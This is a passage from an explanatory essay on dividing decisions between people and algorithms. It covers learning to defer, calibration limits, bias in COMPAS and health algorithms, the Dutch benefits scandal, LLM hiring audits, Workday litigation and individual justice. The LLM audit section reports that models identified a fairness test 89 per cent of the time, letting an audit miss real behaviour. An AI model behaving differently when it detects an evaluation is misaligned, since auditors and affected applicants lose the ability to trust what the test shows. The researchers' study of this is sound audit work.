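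The doctors were wrong in about 5.5 per cent of cases and the algorithm in 4 per cent, but the doctors were less likely to err on about 5 per cent of the images. Choosing between them by overall error rate would have sent those images to the algorithm too. Raghu and colleagues trained two further models to predict how likely the doctors and the algorithm were to be wrong on each image. They ranked the images by the difference, gave the algorithm those where it had the greatest advantage, and divided the doctors' effort among the rest. The error rate fell to roughly 3.5 per cent.

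Some of that gain came from second opinions, since automating the easy images let several doctors look at each hard one. An agency that automates its easy cases and then cuts staff shouldn't expect the full gain.

Raghu and colleagues also considered a planner who gives extra weight to the algorithm's errors because they are harder to find and correct. Even a very large weight would not rule out automation altogether, because their method picked out 44 per cent of the images, and the algorithm made no errors on those for the weight to multiply. Some cases can therefore be automated even when the stakes are high, provided that someone can identify them in advance.

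In triage of this kind, the diagnostic algorithm already exists and a second step allocates the cases. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, in which a model learns to take into account the strengths and weaknesses of the person who will receive its cases. At each rate of deferral, this model was more accurate than one that simply rejected uncertain cases. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to train a classifier and a deferral rule together from samples of the expert's decisions. When all errors are equally harmful and review takes no resources, the ideal rule is to defer a case if the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about it.

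Later work models experts more realistically, including their limited time. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), Alves and colleagues estimate whether a given expert will be right about a given case and assign cases within each expert's workload limit. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) lets the cost of review change with the queue. In the worked example, a review cost of 60 might be right when the queue is short but far too low when 5,000 people are already waiting.

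A reviewer's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7 per cent of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7 per cent in the late morning. If the reviewer in the example cleared false positives at those rates, a case with *p* = 0.98 would be worth sending to her early (169 against the machine's 180) but not later (189). The paper presents a system that tracks an expert's recent accuracy and adjusts which cases it sends. In tests with simulated experts, it outperformed standard learning to defer. However, it needs feedback fairly soon on whether the expert was right, and a welfare office may not have that until an appeal succeeds a year later.

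### Cases that look the same

All these methods need some way to tell which cases suit the person and which suit the machine. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person who can't tell some cases apart. She chooses whether to decide a case herself or hand it to a machine without checking its answer. She sees some features of the case and the machine sees others. If several cases look alike to her, she has to hand over all of them or none.

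The main example has sixteen equally likely cases. The correct action in each case is a number, and the loss is the squared distance between the action taken and that number. The person and the machine can each distinguish four types of case, but their types differ. Each row below is one type that the person can recognise, containing four cases that she can't tell apart.

| Correct actions in the four cases | Person's average loss | General machine | Machine built for handoff |
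| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8, 0, 40, 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| 0, 8, 40, 0 | 272 | 78 | 14.2 |
| 40, 40, 40, 40 | 0 | 590 | 1,049 |
| 8, 0, 40, 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |

The general machine is the one that does best when it decides every case. The person keeps the third type of case, where she is always right, and hands the machine the other three. Together they have an average loss of 54.5. But the designer has fitted the general machine partly to the third type, which it will never receive. A machine fitted only to the other three types does much better on them, and the average loss falls to 5.3. If this second machine decided every case, its average loss would be about 268, compared with 202 for the general machine. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the gap between the best standalone machine and the best delegate can be arbitrarily large, and that finding the best delegate is computationally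 intractable in general. Their person is idealised, since she knows how well the machine does on each type she recognises and always hands over cases accordingly.

Most agencies do the reverse, letting the machine decide by default and pass some cases to a person. The same difficulty arises. The caregiving software in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's example could not distinguish an amputee from someone with healthy feet. It would have computed the same *p* for both, so no threshold on *p* could have sent the amputee to a person without also sending the other case. Greenwood and colleagues point out that when the roles are swapped, their results apply to training the person. She should become good at the cases the machine sends her, which may not be representative of all cases.

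Choosing between a person's decision and a machine's can also waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the person and the machine each see one of two relevant facts. In some cases both are wrong, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them does worse than a decision based on both facts.

### Where the rule breaks

The rule assumes that *p* is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often claims turn out to be fraudulent. Among all claims scored at 0.95, for example, about 95 per cent should be fraudulent. If only 90 per cent of the claims scored at 0.995 are fraudulent, the software's average loss on each is 900 rather than 45, and the rule has left it to decide claims that should have gone to the reviewer.

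Calibration isn't enough. If 2 per cent of claims are fraudulent, a program that scores every claim at 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes this point about forecasts that only repeat the average, and adds that software can support good decisions at a given threshold even if its probabilities are wrong elsewhere. In the worked example, the accuracy of *p* matters most near the thresholds of 0.48 and 0.98. It must be especially accurate near 0.98, where an error of one or two percentage points can change who should decide.

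Yu and colleagues ran into this problem. Their model of the software's errors ranked risky days slightly better than the software's own confidence did, but it had to locate a 1 per cent threshold using only 1,195 past days. It sent more days to review than Chow's rule did and cost more overall, 0.567 a day against 0.416. Rare outcomes make this problem worse. Across 25 clinical conditions, *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found that models gained less from setting aside uncertain cases when they were worse calibrated on patients who had the condition, usually the smaller group. Selective labels make calibration even harder for courts and lenders to check.

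A rule for choosing which cases to review can work well on familiar data but fail on unfamiliar cases. When Yu and colleagues applied their software to ten other river stations, it was wrong on between 34 and 83 per cent of days, but Chow's rule sent at most 36 per cent of them to review. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that classify satellite images. Setting aside the least confident tenth of predictions improved accuracy on clean images, but the benefit disappeared as the images got worse, and for the most overconfident models, setting predictions aside eventually lowered accuracy. Recalibrating on familiar data may not fix this. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), a standard recalibration method made the probabilities more accurate without improving the choice of which cases to set aside.

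A separate check on how far a case lies from the training data can help, because it doesn't rely on the model's confidence. Yu and colleagues added one, and it flagged every day at every new station. That was the safe response, but an agency whose check flagged every case would need enough staff to review them all. The check would also miss a change in what the data mean. If parliament changed which part-time workers may claim benefits, their wage records would look the same as before.

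Some harms, such as a month in jail, have no agreed value in caseworkers' hours. Franc and colleagues analyse two ways to choose a rule without stating such a value. An agency can set a maximum error rate for automated decisions and automate as many cases as that allows, or it can fix the share of cases it will automate and minimise the errors among them. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, a threshold on expected loss, so the agency still values the harm implicitly. With the other figures in the example unchanged, an agency that let the machine act whenever *p* was above 0.90 would be valuing a false accusation at no more than about 1,400.

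The choice also depends on who sets the cost figures. The agency pays the 60 for review, but the claimant bears most of the 9,000. If the agency counted only its own expenses, say 500 to handle a complaint, the machine's expected loss at *p* = 0.95 would be 25, and review would not seem worth the 60.

Finally, the rule treats each case separately. Suppose the agency has 10,000 claims at *p* = 0.995, which the rule leaves to the machine alone. If the errors are unrelated, about 50 people will face false accusations. But the remaining half per cent might instead be the chance that the software misreads a whole type of pay record, so that it falsely accuses either nobody or all 10,000. The expected number is 50 in both situations, and the rule treats them the same. The difference matters greatly to the people accused, because an appeals office that can clear 50 cases a month would need more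 than sixteen years to clear 10,000.

Shared errors also make a review more valuable than the deferral rule implies, because one case is evidence about the others. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 of the 10,000 claims at random before the accusations go out. The deferral rule would not have sent her any of these 20, and her time costs 1,200. Even if she wrongly confirms 70 per cent of false positives, she'll overturn about six of the claims if the software has misread the records, compared with one or two if it hasn't. Six overturned claims would be enough warning to stop and investigate, and the fault would otherwise cost 90 million.

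## When does the risk of bias call for a human decision?

A software fault that produces 10,000 false accusations at once is unlikely to affect people at random. If the program misreads fortnightly pay, and most people paid fortnightly are migrants, its errors fall mainly on migrants. The program is then biased, meaning that it disadvantages one group in a way the purpose of the decision does not justify. Caseworkers can be biased too, so bias in an algorithm isn't enough to show that a person should decide instead. Whether a person should decide depends on how the bias arose and whether that person would remove it, repeat it or add their own.

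### Where the bias comes from

A model can learn from records that misrepresent the population. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of police who stop more people with an immigrant background. Their records then contain more offences by immigrants, even if immigrants offend no more than anyone else, and a model trained on them rates immigrants as riskier. If the police respond by patrolling immigrant neighbourhoods more heavily, they record more crime there, and the next version of the model learns from those records.

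Complete records can also be biased. In the 1980s, a British medical school developed a program to sort applications, using earlier admission files as examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the staff who made the earlier decisions had done so. Returning the applications to the same staff would have restored the original bias.

An algorithm trained on accurate data can still be biased if its developer chooses the wrong target. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to find patients who need extra help. It predicts health care costs as a proxy for illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients, they looked healthier than they were, and at the same score they were considerably sicker than white patients. The researchers estimated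 that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A nurse who checked the algorithm's selections would not have solved this, because the patients it had passed over were not on her list. The researchers reduced the bias by 84 per cent by changing the target to combine predicted health with predicted cost.

Deleting race or sex from the inputs seldom eliminates the risk of bias, since other inputs contain some of the same information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that criminal risk tools leave out race but usually include age, and Black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white ones. Deletion can even hurt the group it is meant to protect. For example, a tool that ignores sex may overstate the risk that women will reoffend, because it treats them like men with similar records.

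Even when a score is even-handed, officials can introduce bias into decisions by following it for one group and overriding it for another.

### The COMPAS dispute

A tool can pass one reasonable test of fairness and fail another. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of the Black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23 per cent of the white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that its ratings were about equally reliable for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63 per cent of the Black defendants and 59 per cent of the white defendants did reoffend.

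Both sets of figures are right. ProPublica compared false positive rates, the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool flags. Northpointe compared precision, the share of flagged people who reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) explains why the two tests conflict when prevalence, the share of a group that reoffends, differs between groups.

The reason is arithmetic. The number of people correctly flagged is the number who reoffend multiplied by (1 − false negative rate), where the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. If precision is 0.6, every six correct flags come with four wrong ones, so the number wrongly flagged is the number correctly flagged multiplied by (1 − precision)/precision. Dividing that by the number who do not reoffend gives:

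false positive rate = prevalence/(1 − prevalence) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

The table applies this to two invented groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 325 | 195 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 217 | 130 |
| Precision | 60 per cent | 60 per cent |
| False negative rate | 35 per cent | 35 per cent |
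| False positive rate | 43 per cent | 19 per cent |

To lower group A's false positive rate to 19 per cent, a court would have to accept either unequal false negative rates or unequal precision between the groups. If precision stayed at 60 per cent, the tool would miss 72 per cent of the reoffenders in group A. If the false negative rate stayed at 35 per cent, precision in group A would have to rise to 78 per cent, and the same flag would then be stronger evidence against a member of group A than against a member of group B. In the COMPAS data, about 51 per cent of the Black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants reoffended, and the tool missed 28 and 48 per cent of those reoffenders respectively. The formula then gives false positive rates of 44 and 23 per cent, close to the COMPAS figures.

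The same arithmetic applies to a judge. If she is right equally often about the people she jails in each group, and misses the same share of reoffenders in each, then in the group that reoffends at a higher rate she also jails a larger share of the people who would not have reoffended. Giving her the decision would leave this conflict between measures of fairness in place and make it harder to see.

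In criminal justice, prevalence is often measured by arrests. Suppose that half of each group reoffends, but the police catch all the reoffenders in group A and only 60 per cent of those in group B. The records then show a prevalence of 50 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B, as in the table. If the tool flags caught and uncaught reoffenders at the same rate, all 130 of group B's supposed false positives are reoffenders who were not caught. Every flag in group B is then correct and four in ten in group A are wrong, but an auditor with only the arrest records would report equal precision.

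### Recruiters and language models

Researchers have measured human bias in hiring directly through correspondence experiments, in which they send employers fictitious applications that differ only in a detail such as the name, and count the callbacks. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarises the two main US studies. Bertrand and Mullainathan found in Boston and Chicago that applicants with distinctively white names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent roughly 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a gap of 1.6 points. The gap varied widely between companies, and the worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the callbacks that Black applicants lost.

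In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argued that bias of this kind is easier to find and remove in an algorithm than in a person. Even with 83,000 applications, researchers can't identify which recruiter at a company was biased, and a biased recruiter may sincerely deny it. Nobody can rerun a recruiter's decision with only the name changed, but an auditor can do this with a program thousands of times. If the results show bias, the developer can change the target or the data, and the correction applies to every later applicant.

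Gao and colleagues ran such an audit on fourteen language models. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles, identical except for a distinctively Black or white name, and asked whether to advance each candidate to a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. A gap in either direction is unequal treatment. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023, so the contrast between generations is less certain than the number of profiles suggests.

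Separate averages for race and sex can also hide how the two interact. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models tended to score women higher, and Black men lower, than comparable white men.

Demographic differences seem to be small in newer models. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about job, loan and emergency-care cases, varying the names. None of their 36 planned tests found a significant demographic difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In yes-or-no decisions about shortlisting, the gap for Black applicants was 0.2 points, and the uncertainty range included zero. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, which is at least comparable to any demographic effect they measured.

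Vohra and Ravikiran also found a problem with the obvious audit, which is to show a model identical applications under different names. Models ranked the applications equal, and when asked openly what the request was for, they identified a fairness test 89 per cent of the time. A vendor could pass such an audit without showing how its model treats real applicants. The researchers therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, and models volunteered that they were being tested only 2 per cent of the time. The researchers still detected no bias. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as one found in an earlier study of charitable aid, but they could not do so in lending or emergency care. These results concern only names, and a model might react differently to dialect or a photograph.

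### What an audit needs

An audit of a product in use is harder to arrange than an experiment on a public model, because someone outside the company needs access to the system and data about the people it assessed, and someone with power over it must be willing to act. The vendor of COMPAS publishes little about how the tool works, so researchers have had to reconstruct its method. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits for 18. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools.

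Rejected applicants who suspect bias can sue, and *Mobley v. Workday* is the main US test of such suits. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use Workday's screening software and got none of them. He relies on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if no one intended it to. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, a presidential order has since restricted the federal employment regulator's use of that theory, but private plaintiffs can still use it.

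The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let applicants over 40 join together in an age claim against Workday. The court reasoned that whether Workday's software disadvantages older applicants is a common question, however much weight each employer gives to its recommendations. Workday had argued that its system cannot reject anyone without some participation by the employer, but the judge replied that the claim covers taking part in a decision, not just rejecting people automatically. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that in June 2026 she also refused to dismiss a claim that the software filters people by proxies such as gaps in employment, which may reflect illness or disability.

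No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse wider classes that could include millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. Workday argues that recruiters make the decisions and that its technology considers only qualifications. It also says that most customers have never used the feature that compares applicants' skills with a job posting, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*.

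Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. This fairly challenges the claim that the software caused the rejections, but it does not establish that the rejection rates were the same. A more basic problem for the plaintiffs is that, according to Workday, the data they obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age. An employer that never records a protected trait can't consult it when hiring, but then nobody can easily check whether its software disadvantages people with that trait.

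### Rejection by the same model everywhere

Mobley's complaint also raises a problem that an audit of one employer would miss. Suppose that ten employers each wrongly screen out 30 per cent of good applicants. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that a good applicant is rejected by all ten is 0.3 to the power of ten, or about six in a million. If all ten use the same model with the same settings for similar jobs, 30 per cent of good applicants are rejected by all ten, even though each employer's error rate is unchanged.

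*Picking on the Same Person?* (2022), by Bommasani and colleagues, found in experiments that models sharing training data were more likely to fail the same people. How far this happens on Workday's platform is in dispute, because the company says different firms built the features and each customer configures them.

Human prejudice is widely shared too, but the hiring experiments suggest that it varies enough between companies for a Black applicant to find employers with little of it. A single model used by many companies could therefore do more harm to the people it rejects than recruiters would, even if its average bias is smaller. A recruiter at each company would help only if she read applications the model had ranked low. Employers could also use different models or, as *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) suggests, add some randomness, so that an applicant rejected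 by one company still has a chance at the next.

### When officials depart from the score

Human discretion has reduced racial disparities in some places. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect see a risk score before deciding whether to investigate. Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied four years of these decisions. The disparity between Black and white children in the rate of investigation was 9 per cent with the workers deciding, and would have been 20 per cent if the algorithm had decided alone. In interviews, the workers said they considered the whole situation and allowed for the algorithm's limitations. A smaller disparity doesn't prove that they chose the right children to investigate, and the effect on accuracy was less clear.

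In Virginia, judges receive risk scores when they sentence people for certain felonies. Stevenson and Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), found that racial disparities grew in the courts that appeared to use the scores most. This result combines the effects of the scores and the judges' discretion, so it can't show how much judges' overrides of the scores contributed. Albright looked at overrides alone, in bail decisions, and found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

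Officials also affect the score before any judge sees it, in ways that testing the formula for bias would not reveal. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions, most of them in Virginia. The state's tool includes a question about whether a defendant works at least 20 hours a week. One officer said he didn't care whether the work was on the books, because he thought the question was about how people spent their time. A colleague who counted only on-the-books work could give the same defendant a worse score. Officers in one jurisdiction suspected jail staff of falsely reporting that defendants had declined the interview, to avoid arranging it. Without an interview there is no score, and a judge may take the missing score as a refusal to cooperate.

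### The Netherlands: a scandal and an abandoned model

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials and a biased model each worsened the harm done by the other. Between about 2005 and 2019 the tax administration wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of fraud, sometimes over a missing signature, and demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the risk model the administration used from 2013 to select applications for checking. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official examined the applications with high scores but was not told why the model had picked them. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and that December the data protection authority fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

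Requiring a person to review each case would not have prevented this, because a person already did. Removing the model would not have been enough either. Officials had also investigated groups of parents on their own suspicions, and they, not the model, demanded that parents repay the whole benefit over small mistakes.

Amsterdam tried to avoid such a disaster when it built Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project in 2025. The city chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, gave it 15 inputs that excluded nationality and gender, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. In testing, it still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers removed most of the difference by reweighting the training cases.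 But in a live pilot in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, and the city dropped it after spending roughly 500,000 euros.

Amsterdam had full access to its model, data on its applicants and a willingness to stop, all of which most auditors lack. Even so, its correction for bias worked on old cases but not on new ones. The city put caseworkers back in charge because the model offered no improvement. That is a good reason, but it does not mean that the caseworkers were unbiased.

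### Person, correction or neither

Concern about bias supports a human decision when the person has relevant information that the model lacks and makes decisions with smaller unjustified disparities than the model's would have. Allegheny County's child welfare screening comes closest to meeting both conditions. An agency can compare the disparities only if it records both the algorithm's recommendation and the final decision, as the county did. A general belief that people are fairer can't replace those records, since recruiters have been found to treat equivalent résumés differently depending on the applicant's name.

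A corrected algorithm is the better choice when the bias comes from something the developer can change, such as the target, and independent testers can confirm on new cases that the change worked. The health-cost algorithm is a good candidate because doctors' records contain better measures of illness than spending. The corrected version also has to do better than the people it would replace. A hiring model with a gap of half a point might be an improvement on recruiters with a gap of 1.6 points, provided it isn't the only model in the market. If prevalence differs and the fairness tests conflict, people have to decide which inequality to accept, but a legislature or public authority can make that choice once, openly, instead of leaving it to each judge.

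Sometimes neither an algorithm nor a human decision-maker avoids bias. If the only records of fraud come from years of investigating mostly migrants, a model trained on those records and a caseworker with experience of the same cases may have the same mistaken picture of who commits fraud. An agency can instead randomly select applications to check. Random checks find less fraud per case than checks guided by a good model, but they don't single out any group, and they show how common fraud is among people nobody had thought to investigate.

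## Which decisions need judgement of the individual case?

When an agency picks an applicant at random for a check, the applicant at least meets a caseworker, who may learn something the forms don't cover. People who want a human to decide often appeal to this possibility, saying that every case is different and that software can't use judgement. Their complaint combines three claims, each with its own remedy.

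The case for individual judgement can rest on missing facts, an open-ended standard, or conflicting aims. Suppose a child protection office gets a call about a boy with bruises. The worker who answers may have information the model lacks, for instance that the mother's violent partner moved out last week. The law may require her to act if the boy is at risk of "serious" harm, and she then has to decide what counts as serious in a home that is chaotic but affectionate. An investigation might also protect the boy but drive away a family that was about to ask for help. Officials who agree about the facts and the law can still disagree about which of these matters more.

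If the model lacks facts, the office can add a question to the form or let staff add a note. If the standard is open-ended, someone with the authority to interpret it has to do so. If aims conflict, someone entitled to choose between them has to decide, and that may be a legislature rather than front-line staff.

### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared formulas with clinicians, gave the best-known reason for departing from a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes almost every week, but he has just broken his leg. The formula has no input for broken legs, which are too rare to matter in the data, but anyone who sees the cast can tell that he is unlikely to go.

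The example shows that a person can beat a formula, but it doesn't show that people usually do. In a later review quoted by CogSci Summaries, a collection of notes on research papers, Dawes and colleagues accepted that a clinician may beat the formula by spotting a rare fact. But they found predictions more accurate overall when people relied on the formula alone, because clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'".

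In a hypothetical example, a formula is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. One official overrides it in 20 cases and is right in 18 of them, so the total rises to 916. Another overrides it in 200 cases and is right in 40, so the total falls to 780. The second official has some skill, since the formula was wrong in 20 per cent of the cases she picked, compared with 10 per cent overall. But if both kinds of error are equally bad, an override helps only when the formula is more likely to be wrong than right. Since the odds start at nine to one in the formula's favour, a fact justifies an override only if it is more than nine times as common among the formula's mistakes as among its successes. A leg in plaster easily meets that standard, but an impression that a claimant was evasive probably doesn't.

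Meehl's case therefore supports overrides where the exceptions are rare, visible and checked. If an exception is common, the agency can record it and add it to the formula instead. An exception is visible if a second official could confirm it. Checking means comparing overrides with what happened afterwards, which selective labels can make difficult. In the study of 62 bail judges, the few who beat the algorithm used information outside its score better than their colleagues did, but the researchers needed thousands of cases to establish that.

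### When a correct prediction isn't enough

A person may also be needed because the formula predicts something other than what the decision is meant to achieve. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues dispute the assumption that better predictions lead to better decisions. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions based on the prediction. They found 47 possible examples and examined eight closely. The first three columns of the table below follow their description of four of the eight, and the last column gives a question that an accurate prediction would not answer.

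| System | What it predicts | What the decision is | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS (courts) | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear | Whether to release a defendant, or at what bail | Would a reminder or treatment work as well as jail? |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool (child protection) | Foster placement or repeated referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family | Would an investigation make the child safer? |
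| Navigate (colleges) | Varies, for example enrolment until the next autumn | Whether to offer a student help | Would help keep the student enrolled? |
| Upstart (lending) | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate | Would a higher rate itself cause a default? |

The college case is the simplest. Wang and colleagues describe a student who is likely to drop out because he plans to move to another city, and another who is at risk because she is struggling with her work. What the college needs to know is:

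benefit of help = chance of dropping out without help − chance of dropping out with help

Suppose help would lower one student's risk from 80 to 78 per cent and another's from 40 to 20 per cent. A college that ranks students by risk would help the first student, although the second would benefit ten times as much.

Past help can also distort the risk score. Wang and colleagues cite a hospital model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to be readmitted. These patients were at lower risk because doctors had often put them in intensive care, so a hospital that used the score to decide who needed intensive care would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* describes a similar pneumonia case as a self-defeating prophecy. Predictions can also fulfil themselves, as when a court sets high bail because of a defendant's predicted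 risk and the bail makes him more likely to reoffend.

In principle, an agency could solve this problem with better statistics instead of a human decision-maker. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a working paper, calls for researchers to design and evaluate predictive systems as interventions instead of treating prediction as an isolated task. But measuring what an intervention does usually takes an experiment, and a lender might wait years to learn who defaulted. A college adviser can ask a student why he is thinking of leaving. Her estimate of how much he would benefit from help may be poor, but the decision should depend on that benefit.

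Wang and colleagues say they found no problem in which a prediction alone was enough to choose the best intervention, but bail comes closer to being one than this suggests. In the city with the 62 judges, the law let them consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, and jail prevents most of it. If the judge can only jail or release the defendant, a good prediction answers most of the question. It answers much less of it when the judge can also order treatment or supervision.

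### Conflicting aims and a fictional driving test

Decisions with several aims are hard to automate with a predictive model. A college, for example, may want scholars, athletes, leaders and people who have overcome hardship. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* explains that people who write criteria by hand can give weight to each of these, whereas a predictive model needs them all combined into one target. A developer can add up several weighted scores, but the weights soon become unwieldy and people seldom debate them much.

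Handwritten criteria can also hide a choice of aims. The same chapter cites research by Johnson and Zhang on housing authorities, which gave veterans priority over households with especially heavy rent burdens, although helping those households seems closer to the purpose of housing assistance. The authorities rarely explained this priority, but if they had needed to name a target, they would have had to say whom the programme was for.

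Wang and colleagues also object that developers often train a model on one population and sell it for use on another. The Public Safety Assessment, the tool from the Wisconsin trial, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Some places that use it have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending in that data, so its thresholds lead courts there to detain too many people. They add that accuracy is limited, since a model with two inputs predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. People also change their behaviour in response to a score. One proposal would have allocated kidneys by how long each patient was likely to live after a transplant, which would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed while they were young and so given young patients less reason to look after their kidneys. Their last objection is that a serious appeals process costs much of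 the money that automation was supposed to save.

They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show why a particular one isn't harmful. They illustrate this with a fictional US state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. In the example, wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, families move house to improve their scores, and teenagers who fail can't find out why.

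The example is persuasive, but it doesn't favour individual judgement. The state's old rule was an age limit, which treats a careful fifteen-year-old like a reckless one. Most people accept it because it is public, predictable and the same for everyone. Several of the objections to prediction also apply to people. For example, a judge can't foresee an impulsive crime any better than a model can. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, costly and biased, and they cite evidence that well-designed formulas simple enough to work out by hand can be about as accurate as machine learning. An agency that gives up prediction could therefore adopt a published rule instead of a human decision-maker.

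### Individual justice and its critics

Some people object to any decision made by a general rule, however accurate or public the rule is. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) calls the ideal behind this objection individual justice. This ideal requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it, because a statistical model can only generalise from earlier cases.

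Binns (2019) points out that individual justice conflicts with what computer scientists call individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar results. The two are easy to confuse, but testing for individual fairness requires deciding which people are similar, and individual justice rules out that comparison.

Legal writers defend discretion in individual cases. *Proceduralizing control and discretion* argues that the discretion of legal decision-makers provides proportionality and common sense and prevents gross miscarriages of justice. In *A matter of justice*, Bonicalzi warns that pushing for uniformity in the courts could leave judges unable to bend a rule when circumstances require it.

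*When is automated decision making legitimate?* sets out the main reply, which comes from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. In one example, an insurer charges a skilled driver more for her red sports car because drivers of such cars have more accidents. She objects and offers to install a device that records how she drives, and the insurer lowers her price. The recording is useful only because the insurer can compare it with recordings of other drivers and their accidents. So although the insurer now seems to treat her as an individual, it has put her in a smaller and more suitable group. A caseworker who finds a claimant believable does something similar when she draws on her experience of other claimants.

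Schauer's reply is strongest where the decision depends on what someone will do, because predicting that requires generalising. It is weaker where the decision depends on what someone has already done and why. The share of frauds among people with mismatched wage records couldn't establish whether Martin herself meant to deceive the Michigan unemployment agency. An official would still have used some experience in judging her explanation, so requiring a decision "without generalising" is too strict. A more practical version of individual justice would require the official to hear relevant facts that the person offers and to ask whether the rule serves its purpose in that person's case. Claimants can often supply such facts easily, so it is hard for an agency to justify refusing to hear them.

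Discretion also produces inconsistency. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use that word for unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same. They describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same risks separately. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by around 10 per cent, but the median difference was 55 per cent. An agency's average can look right even when individual decisions are wrong, as when one official wrongly refuses a claimant and another wrongly pays a different one.

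Two officials may disagree because one has noticed an unusual fact that should change the decision. But an applicant who gets a different result only because her file went to a different official has not received individual justice, since nothing about her explains the difference.

### Rationing overrides

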